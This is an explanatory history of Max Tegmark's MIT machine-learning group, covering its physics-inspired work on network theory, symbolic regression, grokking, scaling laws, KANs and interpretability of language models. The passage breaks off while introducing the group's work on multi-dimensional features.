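# Max Tegmark's AI research group at MIT: its history, members and alumni

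## From cosmology to machine learning, 2016 to 2020

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His research group worked mainly on cosmology until the mid-2010s, then took up machine learning. At first it tried to explain why neural networks work and to find physical laws in data. Later it studied what happens inside the networks. The group is now called the Tegmark AI Safety Group.

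Tegmark comes from Stockholm, earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994 and joined MIT in September 2004 after time in Munich, Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania, according to MIT's profile of him. His cosmology research mostly used observations of the sky to measure the free parameters of cosmological models. His work with the Sloan Digital Sky Survey on how galaxies cluster shared first prize in *Science* magazine's "Breakthrough of the Year: 2003", according to Scientific American. The American Physical Society made him a fellow in 2012, and its citation, which Encyclopedia.pub reprints, also mentions measurements of the cosmic microwave background (the oldest light in the universe) and a new technology for low-frequency radio telescopes. MIT's profile says his main focus is the "physics of intelligence", though he continues to work in cosmology through the HERA radio telescope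 collaboration.

Wiblin and Harris (2022), in an interview with Tegmark for the 80,000 Hours podcast, date the group's switch to machine learning to six years earlier, in 2016. Tegmark gives several reasons for it. As a teenager he had decided that the two biggest questions he could think of were about the universe and the mind, and by the time of the switch he had spent 25 years on the first. He had also resolved, on 1 January 2015, to stop complaining about anything he was not working to fix, and one of his complaints was that few people took AI safety seriously. That resolution explains his organising better than his change of research. He credits it with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit he leads, though the institute dates from 2014. The reason most directly related to the research is his dislike of black boxes. On his undated page at the Future of Life Institute, he writes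 that the best hope for safe, very capable AI is to replace opaque networks with "intelligible intelligence".

The papers give a more reliable chronology than these recollections and statements of purpose. The first, from August 2016, is about why neural networks work at all.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curved function, usually written σ. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. The numbers the units produce for a given input, such as a photograph, are called activations.

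Training sets a network's weights. A program compares the network's outputs with the right answers, measures the mismatch as a single number called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating the process many times. Tegmark described this to Wiblin and Harris as tweaking knobs, about 200 billion of them in the largest systems of 2022. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so a network can work very well while its makers have little idea how. The group later entered mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers look inside trained networks for the representations and algorithms they have learned.

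### Why small networks can be enough

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), Henry Lin, Tegmark and David Rolnick set out to explain how neural networks can work with so few weights. Lin was a collaborator from Harvard's physics department, and Rolnick came from MIT's mathematics department. Mathematicians had long known that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any smooth function if it is big enough, but the size required can be enormous. For example, there are 256 to the power of a million possible grey photographs with a million pixels and 256 shades. An arbitrary rule for how likely each one is to show a cat would need a list with that many entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of weights can tell cats from dogs.

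Their answer is that the world does not produce arbitrary functions. They work with the negative logarithm of a probability, H = −ln p(x|y), where y is the cause (a cat, say) and x is the data (the pixels). Physicists call this quantity a Hamiltonian, a kind of energy. If a network can compute H for every candidate cause, one standard final layer turns the results into the probability of each cause. The difficulty of the task therefore depends on how complicated H is, and in physics H tends to be simple. It is usually a polynomial of degree two to four, so only a few variables interact at once. It is often local, meaning things directly affect only their neighbours, and it often has symmetries, so the same rule holds everywhere.

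These restrictions greatly reduce the number of coefficients. For a sound recording made of 1,000 successive air-pressure readings, a general quadratic H has 501,501 coefficients. If each reading interacts only with the ones next to it, 2,000 remain, and if the rule is also the same at every moment, only three do.

A polynomial needs only addition and multiplication, and a network's units already add. Lin and colleagues therefore had to show that a few units can multiply, and four are enough:

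uv ≈ [σ(u+v) + σ(−u−v) − σ(u−v) − σ(−u+v)] / 4σ''(0)

Near zero, σ looks like a constant, plus a slope term, plus a bend term σ''(0)u²/2. In the formula the constants and slopes cancel. The bend terms leave σ''(0)[(u+v)² − (u−v)²], which equals 4σ''(0)uv, and the division leaves uv. The leftover error shrinks with the inputs, so the trick is to scale the inputs down first and scale the answer back up. With the exponential function as σ, the formula gives 0.0613 for 0.2 × 0.3. Divide both inputs by ten, multiply the result by 100, and it gives 0.06001. (Some choices of σ have no bend at zero. Adding a constant to the input moves the calculation to a point where there is one.)

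Deep networks need far fewer units than shallow ones to multiply many numbers. A deep network can multiply 32 numbers in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, and finish after five rounds. At four units per multiplication, this takes 124 units, or roughly 4n for n numbers (the paper gives "4n = 160", but 4 × 32 is 128). Lin and colleagues prove that the minimum for a network with a single hidden layer is 2ⁿ units, or 4,294,967,296 for 32 numbers. They connect the advantage of depth to the way natural data are generated in steps. A few cosmological parameters determine the density ripples of the early universe, the ripples determine the pattern of the microwave background, and the background plus noise gives the map that a satellite records. A network that reverses these steps one at a time needs multiple layers. Rolnick and Tegmark studied the benefits of depth further in *The power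 of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017).

The theorems are solid, but they concern what a network of a given size can represent. Lin and colleagues deliberately left aside whether training will find the right weights. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) criticises this gap. It accepts that the useful functions are a tiny minority, but argues that the interesting question is how networks find the ones that recognise a dog from its pixels. The physics argument is also less rigorous than the mathematical one. Nobody has written down a Hamiltonian for photographs of cats, and simple laws can generate messy data when some of the variables are unobserved, as Lin and colleagues concede.

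### Getting formulas back out

If the functions of physics are simple in a few known ways, a program can look for these properties and use them to recover the formula. The group worked on this next. Tailin Wu built the first version. He finished an MIT physics doctorate in 2019 on what his current employer, Westlake University, describes as "AI for Physics and Physics for AI". In *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, Wu and Tegmark (2018) wanted more than accurate prediction, because a physicist cares whether gravity weakens with distance to the power 2 or to the power 1.99999314, and an ordinary loss function is almost the same for both.

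Their program watched a ball move through a simulated world with, for example, gravity in one corner, a spring force in another and walls that it bounced off. It received only the ball's positions. It trained several small networks at once, which Wu and Tegmark call theories, each paired with a classifier that marks out where the theory applies. The loss for each data point was a harmonic mean over the theories, a kind of average that the best performer dominates, so every theory improved mainly where it was already ahead and they divided the world among themselves. The program then counted how many bits it would take to write down each theory and its errors, and replaced fitted numbers with whole numbers or fractions wherever that made the total shorter. In one region the training had produced coefficients such as −0.99999994 and 1.99999999. After rounding, the horizontal motion followed

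x(t+2) = 2x(t+1) − x(t) + 0.010882

which is constant acceleration in discrete time steps. The description of the theory in that region had shrunk from 212.7 bits to 55.6. The program also merged similar theories by turning the constants that differed into adjustable parameters, and it stored old theories to try on new worlds.

The program solved 92.5% of 40 such worlds, meaning it recovered every rational constant exactly. An ordinary network of similar size solved none, and its squared errors were about a billion times larger. A version of the program without the stored theories still solved 90%, but the theories cut the training needed to reach a rough fit from 83 passes through the data to 15. On a charged double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, the program solved nothing exactly and predicted about as well as the ordinary network, though it was better at telling the two regions of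 the pendulum's world apart. Wu and Tegmark call the problems they solved easy, and point out that a standard network could have done the forecasting if someone had labelled the regions in advance.

AI Feynman was the more practical tool. It performs symbolic regression, which means finding an explicit formula that fits a table of numbers. Johannes Kepler did this when he spent four years working out that an ellipse fit the data on Mars's orbit. Trying every formula in order of length works in principle, but the number of formulas grows exponentially with length, so finding even a moderately long one can take longer than the age of the universe. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) gets round this by breaking the problem into pieces. Tegmark developed the concept and supervised the work, and he shared the programming and writing with Silviu-Marian Udrescu, who was also in MIT's physics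 department.

Newton's law of gravity illustrates the method. The table lists the force F between two bodies alongside nine inputs: the constant G, the masses m₁ and m₂, and three coordinates for each body. The task is to find the formula F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂−x₁)² + (y₂−y₁)² + (z₂−z₁)²].

1. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units. The program uses this to combine the nine inputs into six pure numbers, among them a = m₂/m₁ and b = x₂/x₁, and it divides the force by Gm₁²/x₁². The formula still to find is now a / [(b−1)² + (c−d)² + (e−f)²], where c, d, e and f are the remaining coordinates divided by x₁.
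2. It tries to fit a polynomial of degree four or less, then tries short formulas by brute force. Neither works yet.
3. It trains a neural network on the table, to get estimates of the function at points where there are no data. Adding the same amount to c and d leaves the estimate unchanged, so only their difference matters, and one variable g = c − d can replace the two. The same test on e and f gives h = e − f. Four variables are left.
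4. It checks whether the function splits into factors with no variables in common. This one does: a function of a, times a function of b, g and h.
5. Each factor goes back to the start as a fresh problem. The first is simply a. The second becomes a quadratic polynomial once the program takes its reciprocal, and the polynomial fit finds it at once.

The whole run took about an hour and forty minutes. The program runs experiments on the network, which serves only as a stand-in for the unknown function and does not appear in the answer.

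Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, against Eureqa, a commercial program that evolves formulas by mutation and selection. With up to two hours of processor time per equation, AI Feynman found all 100 and Eureqa found 71 (the paper's conclusion says 68). The perfect score is less meaningful because they had tuned AI Feynman on those same equations. A second set of 20 harder equations from graduate textbooks is a better test, because they chose it only after fixing the program's settings. AI Feynman solved 90% of these and Eureqa 15%. The brute-force search would have needed about 100 times the age of the universe to find one of the two equations AI Feynman missed, a formula from electrodynamics.

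A third test connects the program to the 2016 argument. On a list of formulas put together without regard to physics, AI Feynman's success rate fell to 66.7%, compared with 48.9% for Eureqa. Its advantage comes from regularities in nature, and it shrinks here because these formulas mostly lack the symmetries and separable parts that the method looks for.

Noise was the main weakness of the first version. It recovered most of the Feynman equations when the data had random errors of one part in 10,000, but fewer than half when the errors were one percent. The equations that needed the neural network also needed between a hundred and a million data points. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) replaced the search for one formula that passes a fixed error threshold with a frontier of candidates, each the most accurate for its complexity, with both quantities measured in bits.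 For kinetic energy data, the frontier includes both Einstein's formula and the schoolbook approximation mv²/2, which is simpler and nearly as accurate at low speeds. Version 2.0 also detects many more ways in which a formula can be split into simpler parts. If x and y enter a function only through some combination h(x, y), then the direction in which the function rises fastest in x and y does not depend on the other variables, and the program can check this on the neural network before finding h. The new version tolerated 10 to 1,000 times more noise on typical equations, and it recovered 73 of the 100 Feynman equations at the highest noise level tested. It also found the formulas for eight of ten probability distributions from random samples.

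The program could not split a complicated formula in a single variable, and brute force might never find it. The search was also harder when the program's vocabulary lacked a function. Without tanh, for example, it had to build the function out of exponentials. A more basic limit was that someone had to choose the variables. Wiblin and Harris say the code took an hour to find the ellipse that took Kepler four years, but unlike Kepler, it started with a clean, computer-generated table already in polar coordinates. In 2020, Udrescu and Tegmark began to address the choice of variables with a program for extracting physical laws from distorted video.

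*Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applies the program to the Moon's orbit, following an earlier recovery of Mars's orbit from the Rudolphine Tables. In both cases, researchers first had to build assumptions into the method. The paper finds that automated symbolic regression is still limited by its need for expert preparation, especially in choosing coordinates, and by the difficulty of telling a real physical effect from noise. Udrescu and Tegmark had looked forward to a computer discovering a useful formula that nobody knew, but their own tests were all rediscoveries of known formulas.

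*A Comparison of Recent Algorithms for Symbolic Regression to Genetic Programming* (2024) treats AI Feynman as already well characterised by a shared benchmark, SRBench, and considers it alongside newer systems from other researchers that use more human knowledge. SciMED involves a scientist in the process, and AI-Descartes feeds domain knowledge into a mathematical optimiser. *SynPAT* (2025), a system that generates artificial physical theories with matching data, still cites the Feynman database of equations.

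### IAIFI

By the time of AI Feynman 2.0, Tegmark and his MIT co-authors were also affiliated with the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), a collaboration between MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts. It opened in August 2020 as one of the US National Science Foundation's first AI research institutes. Wiblin and Harris credit Tegmark with helping to launch it. Its first director was the particle physicist Jesse Thaler, with Mike Williams as deputy. Williams and Thaler write in *Deep Learning + Deep Thinking = Deeper Understanding* that by 2023 it had 26 senior members, 11 of them from MIT's physics department.

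The institute helped recruitment by giving young physicists who wanted to work on neural networks a clearer career path. IAIFI funds postdoctoral fellows who choose their own research problems. Williams and Thaler, with the statistician Alexander Rakhlin, also led the creation of an MIT doctorate in physics, statistics and data science. The first student received it in spring 2021, six more had followed by 2023, and roughly half went into industry. A summer school for doctoral students, which began in 2022, drew more than twice as many applicants as it had places. The institute also put Tegmark's students in regular contact with other physicists who used machine learning. Williams's group, which works on an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, was soon writing with Tegmark's students about how networks learn.

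## Using physics to explain how neural networks learn, 2021 to 2024

Ziming Liu and Eric Michaud both began physics doctorates under Tegmark in 2021 and did much of the group's work on how networks learn. Liu had studied physics at Peking University. In an undated interview for AIVO's *AI + Science*, he recalls deciding as a student there that he was not smart enough for theory and too clumsy for experiments, which left computing. He says he applied to six physics programmes and only MIT accepted him, because of IAIFI. Michaud came from Berkeley with a mathematics degree. According to his website, he had worked on AI safety and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence as an undergraduate.

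Liu divides the field into three parts. "AI for physics" uses machine learning to make discoveries in physics, as AI Feynman was meant to do. "Physics for AI" uses ideas from physics to build better AI, and "physics of AI" uses the methods of physics to explain how AI works.

Liu and Tegmark began with AI for physics. Their program AI Poincaré looked for conserved quantities, such as energy, in recordings of a moving system. A later program searched for them in differential equations. According to Liu's website, it found 14 in a fluid mechanics problem where experts knew of 12, and three in an atmospheric chemistry problem where they knew of two. These results went beyond AI Feynman's rediscoveries. But Liu told AIVO that he and Tegmark then changed direction because they felt there was more left to do in AI than in physics. One result, an example of physics for AI, was the Poisson flow model,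 which generates new data by simulating a charged particle in an electric field. Most of the effort went into the physics of AI, starting with a puzzle about arithmetic.

### Grokking

In January 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks sometimes learn in two stages. They trained networks on tables of arithmetic with some of the entries held back. A network would soon get all its training examples right but fail on the held-back ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Much later, with no change in the training, it would start to get the held-back examples right too. Power and colleagues named this grokking.

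In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, including Michaud, Tegmark and IAIFI's Mike Williams, trace the late success to how a network represents numbers. The network first converts each symbol into an embedding, a list of adjustable numbers. In their simplified version, it computes i + j by adding the embeddings E_i and E_j and passing the result to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Suppose the training examples include 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If E₅ + E₉ happens to equal E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and answers 14 each time. Geometrically, the four embeddings form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues counted the parallelograms in trained networks to predict accuracy on the full addition table, and their predictions agreed well with the measured accuracy.

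Training produces the parallelograms. If two training examples have the same answer, and the decoder never gives the same output for different inputs, the two sums of embeddings must be equal. With the numbers 0 to 3, the examples 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 force E₁ to lie halfway between E₀ and E₂, and the examples 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 force E₂ to lie halfway between E₁ and E₃. All four embeddings are then evenly spaced on a line, and only the starting point and the step remain free. With ten numbers there are 55 possible examples, and a random training set usually contains enough of these constraints to space the embeddings evenly once it covers about 40% of the examples.

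The theory also predicts how long the process takes. Physicists use the term "effective theory" for a simplified description that leaves out the fine detail, and here Liu and colleagues left out the decoder. They replaced the network's real loss with the average of

|E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²

over all the parallelograms that the training set implies, divided by the overall size of the embeddings. Under this loss, each departure from even spacing dies away exponentially, and the slowest one, with rate λ, sets a learning time of about 1/λ. Near the 40% threshold λ drops to zero and the wait becomes endless. Real networks had the same threshold, and they too learned faster with more data, but the theory matched the number of training steps only roughly.

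To study why success is delayed, Liu and colleagues varied how fast the embeddings and the decoder learned, and mapped the outcomes in a diagram like the phase diagram for ice, water and steam. A fast, powerful decoder memorises the table before the embeddings line up. Grokking occurs in a region between this memorisation and learning without delay, so they regard it as a symptom of badly chosen settings. They also tested a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on addition modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. Its embeddings formed a circle just as its accuracy on unseen examples became perfect. Randomly switching off a large share of the decoder's units during training removed the delay.

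### Omnigrok and the size of the weights

This theory applied only to tasks where the ideal embeddings were known. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed a cause that could operate in any network, the overall size of its weights, which they measured by the weight norm w (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). For each value of w, they found the lowest training loss the network could reach and the corresponding loss on unseen examples. Plotted against w, the training loss was L-shaped, high when the weights were too small to fit the data and close to zero at every larger size. The loss on unseen examples was U-shaped, lowest at an intermediate value w_c.

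A network that starts with large weights therefore fits its training data quickly and gets stuck where the loss on unseen examples is still high. The training loss is almost flat there and no longer pushes the weights anywhere. What moves them is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If its strength is γ, the norm falls from its initial value w₀ as w₀e^(−γt) and reaches w_c after a time

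t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

If the weights start at twice the right size, the wait is 0.69/γ, where γ is the strength of the decay, so decay that is ten times weaker makes the wait ten times longer. On modular addition, measured times were proportional to 1/γ over roughly two orders of magnitude. On images the range was narrower, and networks with very weak decay succeeded sooner than the formula predicts.

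The best evidence comes from two experiments that changed the supposed cause of grokking, the size of the network's weights. In one, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that networks normally learn without delay. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial weights by a constant. The network quickly fitted the 1,000 images, but its accuracy on new ones rose much later. In the other, they reduced grokking in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 by rescaling its weights after every step to keep their norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value. Accuracy on unseen examples then rose almost as soon as accuracy on training examples.

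Liu and colleagues concede that enlarging the initial weights is "a bit artificial", and it doesn't explain why grokking occurs on arithmetic tasks at normal weight sizes. They attribute this to the embeddings. With disordered embeddings, the decoder has to learn on the order of p² separate cases for p numbers (12,769 for p = 113), compared with about p once the embeddings are in order. Weights of a suitable size for disordered embeddings are therefore too large for ordered ones. Liu and colleagues had not seen clear grokking in large language models, possibly because language has no ideal representation as orderly as that of arithmetic.

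*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) finds the mechanism plausible but considers it too strict to require that good solutions lie in a spherical shell around one weight size. It also argues that no theory of the time could explain grokking if it occurred in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that does not use a network's weights. Liu, Ziqian Zhong and Tegmark later moved away from weight size too. In *Grokking as Compression*, they attribute the delay to the time a network takes to become simpler, and they measure its complexity by a generalised count of the linear pieces in its function. Weight decay is still important in newer work such as *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), which treats it as the cause of feature learning.

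### Scaling laws and quanta

Michaud's best-known work is about much larger networks. When developers make a language model bigger or train it on more text, its average loss falls smoothly, following a power law. Yet some abilities, such as adding numbers, seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues explain how a smooth curve could result from many sudden gains.

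They assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta after Max Planck's packets of energy. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. It learns the most useful quanta first, and usefulness falls off as a power law, so the k-th quantum matters for a fraction of examples

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number that depends on the data. Suppose each example depends on a single quantum, and the loss on that example is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta still pays the extra b − a on every example that needs one of the others. Its average loss is

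L = a + (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The sum in brackets is approximately proportional to n^−α, so the reducible part of the loss, L − a, falls as n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, a network with N weights can hold a number of quanta proportional to N, so the reducible loss falls as N^−α.

More data helps more slowly. In a training set of D examples, about D × p_k involve the k-th quantum. If a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum, the last one it can learn is the one for which D × p_k just reaches that number. It follows that n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

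With α = 0.5, for example, the reducible loss is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many quanta. The last quantum is then four times further down the list and comes up 4^1.5 = 8 times less often. The network therefore needs eight times as much data to see enough examples of it, but only four times as many weights to store all the quanta.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task made of 500 small puzzles, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each puzzle, the network had to work out whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. It learned each puzzle abruptly, usually the common ones first, while the average loss fell smoothly. So the mechanism can work, at least on data built to suit it. The predicted exponents were less accurate: the theory predicted that loss would fall with training steps to the power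 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, because the network learned rare puzzles faster than expected.

To study real language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and measured the loss on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Across the first six models, the loss was proportional to model size to the power −0.083. At that rate, halving the loss takes a model roughly 4,200 times larger. The seventh and largest model did not follow the trend, and they left it out of the fit. Predictions for some tokens improved suddenly at one model size, as the theory suggests, but predictions for most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues propose that these tokens depend on many quanta at once.

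They then tried to find the quanta. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed the gradient, which lists how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on that token. Two tokens with similar gradients probably depend on the same parts of the network, so they sorted the tokens into 400 groups by gradient similarity. Many groups made sense, such as one whose tokens were each the next number in a sequence that counts upwards. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24.

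They estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the numbers are compatible. This is weak support, because the same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial puzzles, where the right answer was −1.4, and that error is larger than the gap they were trying to judge. They say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and they accept that a smooth process might describe language models more simply.

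Michaud finished his doctorate in 2025 with a thesis called *Decomposing Deep Neural Network Minds into Parts*, and by then the group had revised the quantization model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), by Liu, Michaud, Tegmark and two co-authors, reports that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. In the original model, the number of training steps needed to reach the n-th skill grows as n^(α+1). The new paper's "Domino" model accounts for the way modern training methods adapt their step size, and in it the number grows only in proportion to n. For α = 0.5, halving the reducible loss would then take four times the training steps instead of eight. If the use of skills falls off as 1/k, both models wrongly predict no gain from larger networks, and the paper offers a third model for that case.

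The original paper had also treated quanta as independent, though it suggested that some skills build on others. Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied this hierarchy of skills, and how a single skill can be spread across a network, in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). Outside the group, *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* uses percolation theory, the physics of how clusters form and join up, to argue that natural data can take two forms. Some datasets break up into clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and the quanta account applies only to these. Others form one smooth, low-dimensional surface, and a network improves by approximating that surface more finely.

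### Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks

Ordinary networks were proving hard to explain, and Liu also tried to design one that would be easier to understand. He told AIVO that the Kolmogorov–Arnold Network, or KAN, was the work from his doctorate that he was most proud of. He and Tegmark developed it with collaborators from three other groups, including two Northeastern physicists whom Liu had met at IAIFI events. They released the paper, *KAN*, in April 2024 and published it at a machine learning conference the following year (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

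In a KAN, the connections carry adjustable curves instead of single weights, and the units only add up their inputs. Each curve is usually a weighted sum of a fixed function and a spline, which is a curve made of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly, according to *KAN/H* (2025). KANs are named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved in the 1950s that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable. For n inputs, their construction amounts to a network with one hidden layer of 2n + 1 units, as *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) explains. KANs use the same idea but can have any number of layers.

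For example, a KAN can multiply two positive numbers x and y with three curves, because xy = exp(ln x + ln y). Each input's connection has a logarithm, and the connection leading out of the unit that adds the logarithms has an exponential. A researcher can plot the curves, recognise them and write down the formula, so the formula can come from the network itself, unlike with AI Feynman.

Liu and colleagues report that on small scientific problems, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) matched or beat larger ordinary networks at fitting functions, and that KANs' errors fell faster as the networks grew. In one example from mathematics and one from physics, KANs helped researchers rediscover known laws. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the main drawback is slow training.

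A spline has several adjustable numbers where an ordinary connection has one, so a KAN with fewer units can still take more computation to train, and a fair test has to give both kinds of network the same amount of computation. The bibliography of *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) lists two papers by other researchers on fair comparisons with ordinary networks. Researchers have also replaced the splines with wavelets, Chebyshev polynomials and other families of curves, partly for efficiency. *KAA* (2025), which uses KANs in networks that process graphs, notes that getting good performance from them in practice "can be challenging", and that their successes have been in symbolic regression and in solving differential equations. This evidence supports the claims about small scientific problems better than the hope that KANs would improve mainstream deep learning.

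### From trained networks to readable code

Isaac Liao, who wrote an MIT master's thesis under Tegmark, worked on automatically extracting algorithms from neural networks. In *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023), Liao, Liu and Tegmark used a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to generate solutions at different levels of complexity, and then worked out what each one did. Earlier researchers had written known algorithms into networks, which guarantees that someone can understand the result but rules out finding an unexpected algorithm.

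The researchers tested the hypernetwork on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a list of numbers, so the answer for 3 and −4 is 7. It produced three kinds of solution, which they named the double-sided, convexity and pudding algorithms. They had expected only the double-sided one, which uses the identity |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), with one unit for each side of zero. They could understand all three in hindsight, though the task is very small.

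*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, a system that converts a trained recurrent network into a working program in three steps. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state, its memory, after each item. In a network that has learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, this state may be a long list of decimals, but it only has to record whether the count so far is odd or even.

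1. A tool called an integer autoencoder replaces the decimals with whole numbers. The network becomes a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. The odd-or-even network would have two states.
2. Symbolic regression, in a version for integers or for true-or-false values, looks for a short formula that reproduces the table. Here it would be "switch state if the new bit is 1".
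3. MIPS writes the formula out as a Python program.

In February 2024, Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS and OpenAI's GPT-4 on 62 algorithmic tasks that recurrent networks can learn. MIPS solved 32, including 13 that GPT-4 did not, and GPT-4 solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not. Neither solved the remaining 19. Language models have since become far better at programming, so the near tie applies only to the GPT-4 of that time. The difference in method still matters, because GPT-4 had learned from human-written code, while MIPS used none and took its algorithms from the trained networks.

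Describing a network as a finite state machine is practical only when the network has few states, and language models are far too large for that. Liao's thesis, *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2024), presents three methods for automatically interpreting networks too big to study by hand. One detects representations that need more than one dimension, such as circles.

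## Interpreting language models and the turn to AI safety, 2023 to 2025

From 2023 the group also tried to interpret large language models, and it increasingly described this work as AI safety research. Vedang Lad's May 2024 thesis under Tegmark, for example, was titled *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety*. The group had probably adopted its current name, the Tegmark AI Safety Group, by May 2025, because an undated version of its website under that name lists Subhash Kantamneni as a master's student, and he submitted his thesis that month. Besides him and Tegmark, the site lists four doctoral students: Liu, Michaud, Josh Engels and David Baek.

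On its website, the group invites collaborators who are excited about AI but worried that humanity will lose control of it. Its three aims, in increasing order of ambition, are to diagnose how trustworthy an AI system is, make it more trustworthy, and guarantee that it is trustworthy. To guarantee this, researchers would have to extract the knowledge and algorithms a network has learned, rebuild them in a form they can check mathematically, and prove that the result will do what they want. MIPS was an attempt at the extraction step on small tasks. Tegmark writes on his Future of Life Institute page that he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it beneficial, because it can't do the impossible however smart it is.

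Most of the group's work on language models was about what the models represent and how they use those representations. *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight* (Kantamneni, 2025) also describes research on scalable oversight, the idea that weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones.

### Reading places and dates with linear probes

Wes Gurnee collaborated with the group while he was a doctoral student at MIT's Operations Research Center, advised by Dimitris Bertsimas. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether a model trained only to predict text has an internal map of the world. The study became a chapter of Gurnee's thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (2025).

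Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token it reads. In the largest model they studied, Llama-2-70b, the list has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some property from such a list:

prediction = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

Here a₁ to a_d are the activations. Without changing the language model, the researcher runs it on the names of places whose locations are known, chooses the weights w and the constant b that best predict those locations, and then tests the formula on other names.

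Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six sets of names and ran them through three Llama-2 models and six smaller Pythia models. The probes predicted latitude and longitude for places and a date for everything else. The table gives the probes' accuracy on unseen names for Llama-2-70b, measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Names | Number of names | R² |
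|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 |

Larger models did better, and accuracy rose through the first half of the layers before levelling off. Accuracy was lowest for places in New York, probably because many of them are obscure. A small neural network used as a probe scored 0.926 for places in the world, hardly better than the linear formula, so the information seems to be represented linearly in the activations. Asking the model for a place's location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably reduced accuracy.

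A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may even have built the map itself. If the model recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could learn each country's latitude from its training examples and still score well. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. For Llama-2-70b, this error was 7.1% when the country was in the training set and 16.4% when it was not. Random guessing would give 50%. The probes put an unseen country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself contains the map, because the model could also group places into regions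 that don't follow national borders.

To find out whether models use the information, they looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. One neuron in Llama-2-7b tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a prompt that broke off after the "19" of a year and set this neuron to different values. Changing this neuron alone changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

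That is evidence of a causal effect, but only in three examples. The neuron also seems to serve other functions. When Gurnee and Tegmark switched it off while the model read Wikipedia articles, only two of the ten predictions that worsened most were parts of years, and most of the others were words in titles. They conjecture, but did not show, that language models use these representations in a broader model of the world.

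### Circles for days and months

Language models represent latitude as a single direction in their activations. Another 2023 study, by Samuel Marks and Tegmark, reported that they represent the truth of a statement in the same way. Many researchers suspected that every feature was represented by a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They wanted to identify a language model's basic variables because nobody can turn a model into a program and verify it without knowing them.

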